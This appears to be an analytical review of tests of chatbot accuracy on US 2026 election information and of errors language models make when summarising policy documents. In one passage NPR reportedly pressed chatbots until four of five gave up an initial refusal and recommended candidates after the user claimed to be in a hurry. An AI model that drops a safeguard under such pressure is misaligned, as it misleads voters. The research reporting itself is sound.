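Fifty states and thousands of local authorities set American election rules, whereas the rules on gov.uk come from one government. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* points out that registration deadlines, mail voting procedures and candidate lists differ between states, counties and even precincts, and change with every election. A chatbot therefore has to find the rule for the right place and year.

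Three organisations published tests of the voting information AI chatbots provide before the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue, graded six models' answers to voters' questions in ten states. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned the consultancy Dewey Square Group to test seven products on questions about close races. IFPG's founder, Gardner (2026), announced interim results eight days before the vote in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) of the Washington Post had six chatbots list the races and candidates for addresses in every US county.

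| | De la Fuente and colleagues | Gardner | Schaul and Duncan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Muse Spark | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Google AI Overviews, Google AI Mode, Perplexity | Six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Alexa+, Google AI Mode and Perplexity |
| Answers | 2,400 | 151,872, with error rates from a sample | More than 3,000 |
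| Date | June 2026 | October 2026 for the error rates | Published in October 2026 |
| Graders | Seven analysts, after a first pass by a model | Not named in the announcement | The newspaper |
| Main error counted | Outdated or contradicts the answer key | Outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact | Wrong congressional district |
| Counted separately | Incomplete answers | Errors that could mislead a voter | Guides that name no district |

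### Incomplete answers and wrong ones

De la Fuente and her co-authors wrote 15 ordinary questions for each state, after consulting current and former election officials. Some were the same everywhere, such as whether people can vote by mail. Others concerned local rules, such as how long an Arizona voter has to fix a signature that doesn't match. The team asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search on and no earlier conversation.

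Before grading, the team used official websites to write its own full answer to every question, including the deadlines, exceptions and expected changes a voter would need to know. This let the graders mark AI answers down for omissions as well as errors. A language model flagged possible faults in each AI answer, and the analysts then chose a grade.

Of the answers in English, 71% were accurate and complete. Another 16% had the core answer right but were incomplete or unclear enough that a voter who followed them could miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away. The analysts graded 6% as outdated and 6% as inaccurate in some other way, for instance because the model had invented a requirement.

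| Model | Accurate and complete, English | Accurate and complete, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | below 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% |
| Muse Spark | 61% | 38% |

In English, GPT-5.5 and Gemini were clearly ahead, but the other four models were too close to rank. Each percentage comes from 150 answers, which gives a standard error of about four points, and the models might have answered differently on a second run. Meta's Muse Spark is especially hard to compare with the rest because the team had to type questions into Meta's chatbot by hand, while it tested the other five models through an API, a connection meant for software developers. Analysts graded 300 answers a second time to check for consistency, but the report doesn't give the share of grades that matched.

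Whether an answer mentioned a rule depended a lot on the question. Utah asks people who vote by mail to write four digits of an identity number on their ballot. If they forget, officials can still confirm their identity in 2026 by checking the signature. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Three broader questions about voting by mail produced 36 answers. Nine of them mentioned the digits, and only four of those nine explained the signature check. The models could evidently find the exception but often left it out unless the question was about the rule, and a voter would have to know about the rule already to ask about it.

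The team also wrote five leading questions per state about disputed claims, such as whether voting machines can be hacked. A language model graded these answers, and analysts who checked 5% of its grades judged it 92% to 100% accurate. The six models rejected the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and affirmed it in 1% and 2%, respectively.

Rejecting a question's premise is sometimes a mistake. Five of the six models failed to refute a question about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. One of the two questions on that subject was about the state's 9th District in 2018, where officials found illegal ballot collection and ordered a new election, so a model that accepted that premise would have been correct.

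### Errors that could cost someone a vote

IFPG took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, and they covered candidates and likely winners as well as voting rules. It tried to separate harmful errors from harmless ones. In the October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, but only 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. By that count, more than half of the faulty answers had errors that probably wouldn't stop anyone from voting.

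De la Fuente and colleagues found a similar share of outdated or inaccurate answers in English, 12%, and describe all of them as potentially misleading. That seems too broad, because some of the inaccurate answers got the voter's question right and made a mistake on a side issue. It also seems too narrow, because it leaves out incomplete answers, which the report defines as those that could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. Including them raises the share that could mislead a voter from 12% to about 28%.

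Giving voters a date that is too late is more harmful than giving one that is too early, because they can lose their vote by relying on it. Most of the models gave Arizona voters five business days after the election to fix a mismatched signature, which would have been Tuesday, November 10. The law for 2026 allows five calendar days, so the deadline was Sunday, November 8, and anyone who waited until Monday to fix their signature would have lost their vote. Two of Muse Spark's answers made a worse error by giving Election Day as November 4, a day late. Other answers suggested that anyone may return another person's ballot, but some states make this a crime in some circumstances.

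For Pennsylvania, the models gave an outdated rule that was stricter than the current one. Each of the six said, in at least one language, that officials could reject a mail ballot just because the date on its envelope was missing or wrong. A court had ruled in 2025 that they can't. Voters who believed the outdated rule would date the envelope more carefully and would probably lose nothing. But the error could do harm if someone who had already mailed an undated ballot assumed it wouldn't count. The analysts graded both this error and the Arizona one as "outdated".

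### Claude, Copilot and the companies' objections

According to Gardner, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude was wrong or outdated in one in three answers about voting, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. The announcement gives no separate rates for the other four products, but they would average roughly 7% if all seven supplied equal numbers of answers. The seven rates would then add up to about 97 percentage points (7 × 13.9), of which Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT account for about 68, leaving 29 for the other four.

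Across all subjects, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained a clear error or a misleading claim. Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors, so the average error rate across chatbots is a poor estimate of any single chatbot's rate.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of a story by the American broadcaster NPR, reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected to IFPG's method. Anthropic argued that IFPG did part of its research through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had checked Claude's API answers against those on the web and found them comparable. Outsiders can't verify this because the comparison was internal.

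Testing through the API is unlikely to account for all of Claude's errors. Claude also did badly in the Washington Post's test, where it named the wrong congressional district for more than one address in five. Schaul and Duncan describe a link to verified information below Claude's answers, which suggests that they used the ordinary app. The objection is still reasonable in principle, because a company's own app may give the model extra instructions, or show official voting information, that the API leaves out. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue lists the same weakness among the limits of its study.

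OpenAI objected to a separate, small test by NPR, which posed as three New York voters and pressed five chatbots to say whom to vote for. All five refused at first, but four produced lists of candidates after two or three prompts, often once the supposed voter claimed to be "in a hurry". OpenAI's spokesperson said that an experiment which "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" doesn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That may be a fair criticism of NPR's test, but it doesn't apply to IFPG's finding that one in ten of ChatGPT's voting answers was wrong, because IFPG's questions were common searches.

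IFPG's rates also deserve some caution because the announcement omits the size of the October sample, the identity of the graders and the answer key they used. The error rates come only from the answers that someone graded, so the very large number collected doesn't make up for these omissions. The October figures are also interim. In *Page Gardner and Tim Chambers Talk AI in the Midterms*, Gardner and Chambers (2026) describe the final data set of 312,734 answers and say that skilled people carried out extensive quality checks.

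### Weaker answers in Spanish

Both studies that used Spanish found that answers were worse in Spanish, but in different ways. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. Incomplete or unclear answers account for about ten of those sixteen points. The share of outdated or inaccurate answers rose from 12% to 18%.

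The Spanish answers were at least about as long as the English ones, but they more often left out a deadline, an accepted form of identification or the option of a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they confirm the voter is eligible. When asked whether people can vote by mail, the models gave a complete and accurate answer 77% of the time in English and 42% of the time in Spanish. Literal translation also caused confusion, for example by blurring the difference between a polling place and a county election office.

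The gap between the English and Spanish grades could come from the graders as well as the models, since judging whether an answer is complete takes some interpretation. To check, analysts reread 300 answers side by side, covering 25 questions on which the grades differed most. This was sensible, though the report doesn't give the number of grades changed as a result.

IFPG asked chatbots four questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. Of the answers about voting, 32% were a refusal, an error message or blank, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Only 15% of the Spanish answers' citations to official sources led to a page in Spanish, so a voter who can't read English would have trouble using the rest to check what the chatbot had said.

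If IFPG included refusals in the totals it used to calculate error rates, the error rate among actual answers is higher than the published one, especially in Spanish.

### How an omission became a 48% error rate

The Washington Post's test of voter guides shows why omissions and errors should be reported separately. Every American voter has a House race on the midterm ballot, so a complete guide needs the right congressional district. Schaul and Duncan found that 48% of the guides named no district and that 22% of the rest named the wrong one.

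Of all the guides, 48% named no district, which is a rate of omission rather than error. Of the guides that did name one, 22% named the wrong one. Out of 1,000 guides, 480 would name no district, about 114 would name the wrong one, and about 406 would name the right one. So about 11% of all the guides named the wrong district, and about 59% failed to give the right one, either by error or by omission.

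The Futurism news article *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reported both percentages correctly in its body. But many people see only the line under the headline, which was "A nearly 48-percent error rate", and the summary written for search engines, which said that chatbots were getting basic information wrong at rates as high as 48%.

The headline also singled out ChatGPT. ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity gave the wrong district least often because they typically named no district. Claude and Alexa+ gave the wrong district most often. A chatbot can therefore do well in a ranking by wrong districts if it doesn't answer, or in a ranking by missing districts if it guesses.

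ChatGPT made other serious mistakes, such as telling a voter in Missouri about a Senate race that wasn't happening. Alexa+ made the same error in New York, where it listed Chuck Schumer's seat as up for election. For an address in Wyoming, Claude wrote "Here's what I can confirm" and then listed two people as Senate candidates, but one was running for state treasurer and the other for superintendent of public instruction. The newspaper's story doesn't include an overall rate for invented races or candidates.

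An omission or error in a voter guide is unlikely to stop someone from voting, since the official ballot lists the real candidates. A voter given the wrong district wastes time reading about people they can't vote for. If the district is missing, the voter may go to an official site, or may not notice because the guide looks complete. Most of the guides included a warning about possible mistakes or a reference to a state's own website, but often only at the bottom of a long answer.

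It isn't clear how many people rely on such answers. Schaul and Duncan cite a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. Wilkins cites a Pew Research Center survey from late October in which only 8% of voters had asked a chatbot for it. The first survey's question was about AI in general, so some people may have counted the summaries above search results.

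### Changing rules and unreliable websites

Many of the errors in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test came from rules that had changed. Arizona had moved its primary from August 4 to July 21, but Muse Spark still gave the old date. Minnesota used to require that the witness for an absentee ballot be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. Since 2024, any adult US citizen has been able to serve as the witness, but the models often repeated the old requirement. DeepSeek described the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 answers.

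The pattern of errors differed between states. In Arizona, even the best model gave accurate and complete answers only 70% of the time, and the gap between the best and worst models was 23 points, so up-to-date information was probably hard for all of them to find. The models ranged from 30% to 83% in Ohio and from 27% to 87% in North Carolina. Evidently, only some models could find and apply the rules in those two states.

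These figures probably overstate the problem nationwide. De la Fuente and colleagues chose the ten states partly for their recent election changes, lawsuits or controversies, and warn against treating the results as a national average.

Changing rules can't explain every error. Jevin West, a misinformation researcher at the University of Washington, told the Washington Post that polling places, voting hours and candidates don't change very quickly. The invented Senate races support his point, since each seat comes up for election on a fixed six-year schedule.

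Some of those errors came from the websites that chatbots cite. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT relied on myvotega.com, which labels much of its content as AI-generated and listed the county in the wrong district. The site's owner, who called himself "just a guy with a laptop," has since corrected the page. Another site written largely with AI tools, theballotbrief.com, was among the chatbots' most-used sources.

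An answer can be faithful to such a page and still be false. This also happened with opinion polls. On October 20, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had made up its survey data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that the firm had appeared in AI answers about 15 races. Major poll aggregators had also used its numbers, so a chatbot that relied on well-known sources could still have repeated them.

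Citing official sources is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good answer. Government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations on ordinary voting questions and only 38% of Gemini's, yet these were the two most accurate models. Answers with no citations were much worse, probably because the model hadn't searched the web. Only a third of them were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish.

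One remedy is to give the chatbot official data directly. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) said on October 20 that ChatGPT now included voting information from Democracy Works, a non-profit that compiles it with state and local officials. Anthropic has a similar partnership. The June test came too early to measure the effect of OpenAI's change, and much of the October testing may have come too early as well. Schaul and Duncan write that the partnerships had not prevented significant errors, but a list of registration deadlines wouldn't necessarily help a chatbot identify which congressional district an address is in.

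### Comparisons with 2024

The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* tested three chatbots on 100 questions shortly before an earlier election, the UK general election of July 2024. ChatGPT-4o answered 78% correctly and Perplexity 83%. Google's Gemini declined 90% of the questions, probably because Google had restricted what it could say about elections.

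Those scores are higher than the 71% average for English answers in 2026, but the grading was more lenient. The Reuters Institute counted an answer as correct if its main point was right, even if it contained a smaller mistake. Under a similar rule, the incomplete answers in the 2026 test would also count as correct, raising the average to about 87%. The questions also differed. Nearly half of the British ones asked about claims that fact-checkers had examined, such as whether 7.5 million people were on waiting lists in England's health service. Perplexity said yes, but 7.5 million was the number of cases. There were roughly 6.3 million patients, some of whom were waiting for more than one treatment.

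The graders also had to decide how much a single error should count. ChatGPT-4o named three party leaders correctly but listed Humza Yousaf as leader of the Scottish National Party, a post he had already left. The Reuters Institute marked the whole answer incorrect but acknowledged that "partially correct" would have been defensible.

American tests from the period gave much worse results. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, testers rated about half of the answers from five models as inaccurate, including one from Meta's Llama 2 that said Californians could vote by text message. More recently, nearly 36% of election answers in a test by the company Forum AI contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The tests used very different questions and grading rules, so comparing their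 results reveals little about whether chatbots have improved.

Chatbots handled lists of local candidates poorly in both years. In 2024, Perplexity got only one name right when asked who was standing in Blaenau Gwent and Rhymney, a newly created Welsh constituency. The States United Democracy Center examined nearly 1,000 answers from autumn 2025 and winter 2026 and found improvement, but the chatbots still directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

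## What models add when they answer from policy documents

Many errors in the election tests came from old pages or unreliable websites. Journalists, researchers and officials can avoid that problem by giving the model the relevant documents, such as a court ruling, the record of a hearing or a file of press coverage. Most of the remaining errors are departures from those documents. They include descriptions that appear in none of the documents, opinions that aren't attributed to anyone, conclusions broader than the evidence and recommendations that the researchers never made.

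### Five questions about the TikTok ban

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, collected 300 documents about the legal battle over banning TikTok in the United States. The set contained 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers, roughly what a reporter might gather for a small investigation.

They wrote five questions, ranging from very broad to very specific. The broadest asked for the main arguments for a ban. A more specific one asked how the Supreme Court's ruling in *TikTok v. Garland* compared with a Washington Post article about the case. The most specific asked for the arguments in the ruling point by point, with testimony, data and page numbers.

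Hagar and colleagues put the questions to three products in July and August 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro received every document in its prompt, about 923,000 tokens for the full set. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, and Google's NotebookLM, which cites its sources, used retrieval. The team asked each question with sets of 10, 100 and 300 documents, but ChatGPT accepted at most 100 files, so it gave 10 answers while Gemini and NotebookLM gave 15 each. Every set included the ruling and the Washington Post article, and the team drew the other documents at random.

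One of the authors then read all 40 answers sentence by sentence and graded each error on a scale borrowed from earlier research:

- **Mild:** the answer adds a questionable, superficial detail to information that is otherwise correct.
- **Moderate:** the answer states something clearly false but plausible.
- **Alarming:** the answer fundamentally distorts the source or makes something up entirely.

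Twelve of the 40 answers (30%) contained at least one error. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. Of the errors, 36% were mild, 50% moderate and 14% alarming. In one alarming case, ChatGPT presented a possible ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea that appears nowhere in the document it cited.

### Unsupported descriptions and lost speakers

The borrowed scheme also had categories for the type of error, such as wrong numbers or dates, but nearly all the errors went under "miscellaneous". The team noticed two patterns when it looked through that category.

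One kind of addition was unsupported description. The models said that an article was "written for a general audience" or that a filing was "intended for legal practitioners", although the documents contained no such statements. Both guesses are plausible, and the second is probably true of most legal filings, but a reporter who repeated them would be vouching for something that nobody had checked.

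The other was attribution loss, which Hagar and colleagues also call "attribution drift". A senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about TikTok's dangers, and a source's worries, quoted in a newspaper, became the model's own assertions. Sometimes the answer kept a hedge such as "is seen as" but didn't say who saw it that way.

Omitting attribution is especially damaging in this collection because nearly half of it is legal documents. The two sides in a lawsuit contradict each other, so an answer that doesn't say who made a claim presents one side's case as fact. A checker that looks for each claim in the documents may miss this error. For example, if the answer says that TikTok endangers national security, the checker can find those words in the hearing record and accept them.

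A grader can check for the fault directly. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) gives a model judge a checklist for summaries. One question is whether the summary omits hedges such as "may" or "suggests", and another is how well it attributes each claim to the particular person or study.

Hagar and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that models "don't invent facts; they invent interpretations". They found several made-up quotations and a wrongly expanded acronym in their own coding, and the story about retaliation is an invented fact in the ordinary sense. Their severity grades don't fit the conclusion well either. They classed half of the errors as moderate, meaning clearly false, but a guess about a document's intended audience is more often uncheckable than false. They also don't report separate counts for unsupported descriptions and attribution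 loss.

### What 40 answers can support

The paper is inconsistent about how many answers each tool gave. Its methods section lists 10 answers for ChatGPT, but its results section lists 6 faulty answers out of 15 for ChatGPT and 4 out of 10 for Gemini. The two tools' counts were almost certainly swapped.

Other figures in the paper support this reading. Faulty answers contained an average of 4 errors for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. If Gemini had six faulty answers and ChatGPT four, the total is:

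(6 × 4) + (2 × 3) + (4 × 1.5) = 36 errors

The paper reports five alarming errors and gives their share as 14%, which is correct for a total of 36. The printed counts add up to 31, which would make the share 16%.

| Tool | Answers | Answers with an error | 95% confidence interval | Total errors | Errors per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 | 4 (40%) | 12% to 74% | 6 | 0.6 |
| Gemini | 15 | 6 (40%) | 16% to 68% | 24 | 1.6 |
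| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 (13%) | 2% to 40% | 6 | 0.4 |

Gemini and ChatGPT both have an answer-level error rate of 40%, whichever count belongs to which tool, but Gemini made two thirds of all the errors. ChatGPT made far fewer errors per answer, and its figure was closer to NotebookLM's than to Gemini's.

The exact binomial confidence intervals show which underlying error rates are reasonably compatible with so few answers. NotebookLM's interval overlaps with both of the others, and a true rate of 30% would fit all three tools. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so it is better to test the difference directly. If NotebookLM and ChatGPT were equally reliable, a gap at least as large as the observed one (2 faulty answers out of 15 for NotebookLM, 4 out of 10 for ChatGPT) would still occur about 18% of the time. Combining ChatGPT and Gemini, with 10 faulty answers out of 25,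 only lowers this to about 15%. NotebookLM may well be better, but the study is too small to establish it.

Even these calculations are generous, because they treat the answers as independent even though each tool answered the same five questions two or three times. ChatGPT and Gemini gave faulty answers to the question comparing the ruling with the newspaper article for every set of documents, so that question accounts for five of their ten faulty answers. On the other four questions, each had errors in a quarter of its answers (2 of 8 for ChatGPT and 3 of 12 for Gemini), and NotebookLM had errors in at most 2 of 12.

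Errors also clustered within answers. If the 36 errors had fallen at random across the 40 answers, about 60% of the answers would have contained at least one, but only about 30% did. Someone who finds one unsupported sentence in an answer therefore has reason to expect more. The paper also reports that 64% of the faulty responses introduced inaccuracies or tangents, but 64% is the share of errors graded moderate or alarming, and the share of responses may differ because some contained several errors.

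Only one person did the coding, so we don't know how often a second reader would have agreed. Many decisions must have been close, such as whether "is seen as" loses an attribution or just compresses it. Hagar and colleagues acknowledge that their results are "directional" and can't establish precise rates. They still call ChatGPT and Gemini effectively unusable for unsupervised reporting, and they credit NotebookLM's citations for its lower error rate. The citations may have helped, but the tools also ran different models and handled documents differently, so the test can't isolate the cause.

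### Conclusions broader than the study

Many policy documents rely on scientific research, and a summary can misstate what the research found even if every number in it is correct. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and the *Lancet*.

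They looked for three changes in how a summary stated the results:

- **From particular people to a whole category.** An abstract reported that disinformation had harmed "participants' climate change beliefs". ChatGPT-4 wrote that it "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change".
- **From the past tense to the present.** "Was associated with a lower risk" describes the people in one study, while "lowers the risk" applies to everyone, now.
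- **From a finding to a recommendation.** One abstract said its findings had immediate implications for government communicators. Claude 2 wrote that government communicators "should consider" more formal designs.

Two people coded the texts, and a third, who did not know which texts were machine-written, recoded 100 of them. Agreement was good, with kappa between 0.79 and 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). This is much stronger evidence than 40 answers coded by one annotator.

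The table gives the share of summaries that had a broad conclusion where the original had none. It covers the six newer models, which summarised 100 medical abstracts in March 2025. A dash means the team did not test that request.

| Model | Plain request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 58% | 61% |
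| DeepSeek | 29% | 51% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 26% | 8% |

These rates understate how often models broaden conclusions, because 20 of the 100 abstracts already had a broad conclusion, so their summaries could not count as broadened. When asked to avoid inaccuracies, LLaMA 3.3 broadened the conclusions of 73 of the other 80 abstracts, or 91%.

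Asking for accuracy generally made answers worse, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Across the models, the request nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). According to the paper's discussion, it added as much as 15% in some models, but the paper's table shows a much larger rise for DeepSeek.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who can't stop thinking of a pink elephant once told not to, but they present this as speculation and did not test it. They tried only one wording, which told the model not to "introduce any inaccuracies". A more specific request, such as to keep the past tense and say who took part, might work better. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the output is. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but most users of ordinary chatbot apps can't change it.

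The headline rates may depend mostly on verb tense. The paper breaks down the results for the four older models by type of change, and in every combination of model and request, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense. Evidently a summary was counted as overgeneralised if its tense changed, regardless of any other changes.

The count gives trivial changes the same weight as changes that could affect treatment. In one trivial case, an abstract said that coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. In a case that could affect treatment, a trial found that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and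 safe treatment option" for such patients.

A change of tense could matter a good deal in a policy answer. "The scheme reduced unemployment" describes what happened in one place, but "the scheme reduces unemployment" implies that it would work elsewhere too.

The paper's comparisons also sound more dramatic than the underlying shares. It says LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain broad conclusions, but 39 is a ratio of odds. With the plain request, 89% of the summaries contained a broad conclusion, about four and a half times the 20% of abstracts that did.

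The same caution applies to the comparison with human writers. For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which medical experts write for other experts. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human summaries. The human summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that human summaries from a university press office might have compared less favorably.

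The coders compared each summary with the wording of its source and did not judge whether other evidence justified a broader conclusion. *Generics in science communication* (2026), which studies how laypeople, scientists and models interpret such unqualified statements, found that DeepSeek-V3.1 often defended its readings by citing related findings or scientific consensus. Some of the broader conclusions may therefore be true even though the source doesn't state them. The paper also warns that chatbots may summarise findings more broadly than the scientists who produced them would accept.

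### Recommendations in policy briefs

Models writing policy briefs may also add recommendations for governments. In *Sci2Pol*, Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025) collected 85 scientific papers for which the same researchers had also published a short brief for policymakers. They had 13 models write briefs from the papers and compared these with the published briefs.

One example concerns a paper on who gains when governments pay companies to remove carbon dioxide from the air. The researchers' own brief warned that owners could make windfall profits and that inequality could grow. The brief by the small model Qwen3-8B mostly listed measures.

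| Measure in Qwen3-8B's brief | Closest point in the researchers' brief |
|---|---|
| Public or cooperative ownership | None |
| Progressive income taxes in place of carbon taxes after net zero | None |
| Credits or subsidies for low-income countries | Transfers to the Global South could offset some of the inequality |
| Profit caps | Profit caps could reduce inequality but might lead to too much or too little carbon removal |
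| Climate policies designed to take account of inequality | No specific measure |

Wu and colleagues say the paper contains none of the first four measures. That is hard to believe of the profit caps and the transfers to poorer countries, since the paper's authors discuss both in their brief. Ownership and income tax are more likely to be embellishments, but their absence from a short brief doesn't prove that the full paper never mentions them.

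The two briefs differ more clearly in how they present the measures. The researchers described options and what might go wrong with them. Qwen's brief opened with "Policymakers should consider" public or cooperative ownership, which turns an analysis of inequality into advice. It also left out two of the researchers' main points, that carbon removal could become a trillion-dollar business and that the priority for now is to develop the technology.

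The prompt probably encouraged the additions. The model was asked how the findings might guide or influence policy. Wu and colleagues describe a format for the published briefs that allows no added recommendations or speculation, but the prompt didn't include this rule or any other instruction to leave out the model's own ideas. A person given the same prompt might also have proposed a few measures.

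Larger models added recommendations too. GPT-4o summarised a paper on restricting oil extraction in California and advised policymakers to combine such limits with measures to reduce demand. Wu and colleagues object that demand was outside the study's scope, though the advice itself is sensible. A minister who read the brief would think that the study had tested the combination.

The benchmark doesn't show how often this happens, because its main score for a complete brief combines several qualities. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gives up to five points each for depth, freedom from unsupported claims, readability and usefulness for action, and the score is the average as a percentage. Grok-3-beta came first with 90, followed by DeepSeek-V3 with 84, GPT-4o with 69 and Qwen3-8B with 67. A brief with full marks on three criteria and only one point for freedom from unsupported claims would get 80,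 well above GPT-4o's average. The judge also rewards concrete advice, though its instructions require the advice to follow from the evidence.

Two people scored a sample of ten briefs from each of three models. Their averages were three to five points below Gemini's, but they ranked the models in the same order. This suggests that Gemini's overall scores are reasonable, but provides little evidence about whether it can spot an added recommendation.

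### Newer tests

More recent studies have found similar faults, though mostly in other fields. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that when models rewrote a text, they changed the level of certainty it expressed in up to 75% of outputs. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to strengthen a claim as to weaken it. In one example, Qwen3 8B turned a radiologist's tentative reading of a scan into a definite conclusion.

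Repeated rewriting can make this worse. In medical texts the changes accumulated from one version to the next, while in scientific texts most came in the first rewrite. Policy documents often go through several rewrites, for instance when an official has a model summarise a report and a colleague has another model shorten the summary.

*Possible or Definite?* (2026) offers a finer way to measure the problem. It checks whether rewriting a medical record preserves, reduces, removes or increases the uncertainty in each uncertain statement. The same four outcomes would suit a forecast in a budget report. "The reform may save $2 billion" could stay the same, become "will probably save" or "will save", or weaken to "might conceivably save".

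*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) tests whether models invent an answer when the documents don't contain one. It asks about people or things that don't exist, and scores these questions separately from those the documents do answer. With 128,000 tokens of documents, DeepSeek-V3 read the relevant document correctly 88.3% of the time but invented information in response to 30.4% of the questions about nonexistent people or things. A test with only answerable questions would have missed these inventions.

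*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* also found that most models invented more as the set of documents grew. GLM-4.6's rate rose from 10.2% to 78.6%. Qwen3-Next-80B was among the exceptions, and its rate fell from 40.9% with 32,000 tokens to 15.2% with 200,000. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) likewise reports higher rates with longer documents and large differences between models. GLM 4.5 invented answers 1.19% of the time, while some much larger models exceeded 25%. A reporter who uploads extra documents "just in case" may therefore get worse answers. The TikTok study doesn't give separate error rates for 10, 100 and 300 documents, so we can't tell whether its error rates also rose with more documents.

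Even recent models invent details when they have almost no source material. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 write diary-like entries about a real person's life from instructions, sample entries and a single quotation for each day. For both models, the entries for all 60 sampled days failed a check against the person's records, just as the entries from 2025 had. The task practically requires invention, so the result is weak evidence of how the same models would handle a 50-page ruling. A closer policy equivalent would be asking a model for a full summary of a bill when it has only the title.

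## Reporting what political parties stand for

Germans disagree about whether their country should keep sending weapons to Ukraine, and no document can settle the argument. The position of the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) is much easier to establish, because the party has told voters it is in favour. A grader can therefore check a chatbot's account of a party's position without deciding whether the party is right.

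Two online voting guides publish such positions. Before the German federal election of February 2025, the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) sent the parties 38 policy statements for its guide, the Wahl-O-Mat. Each party answered "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" and could add a short explanation. Voters respond to the same statements and see which parties' answers are closest to their own. According to bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 geht online* (2025), the answers and explanations come only from the parties. Voters used the guide 26 million times before the election, a record announced in bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 übertrifft bisherigen Nutzungsrekord deutlich* (2025).

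The Dutch equivalent, StemWijzer, had 30 statements for the 2025 parliamentary election. ProDemos, the civic education body that runs it, says in its release *StemWijzer voor de Tweede Kamerverkiezing gelanceerd* (2025) that people write and check it without AI. For local elections, ProDemos (2025) also checks that the parties' replies are consistent with their programmes.

Such replies can only show what a party has told voters. The party may vote differently in parliament, and its explanations contain disputed claims. The CDU/CSU, for example, argued that Russia could attack other countries if Ukraine falls. An answer that repeats this forecast must attribute it to the party.

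Some researchers use experts' ratings of the parties instead. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on three issues and asked which party each should choose. The model recommended the right-wing AfD about 1.5 times as often as a matching formula based on expert ratings did, and hardly ever recommended Die Linke or BSW, two smaller parties. This skew could come from errors about the parties' positions or from how the model weighs the issues, so voting advice is a poor test of how well a model reports positions.

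### Two voting tools that departed from the parties' replies

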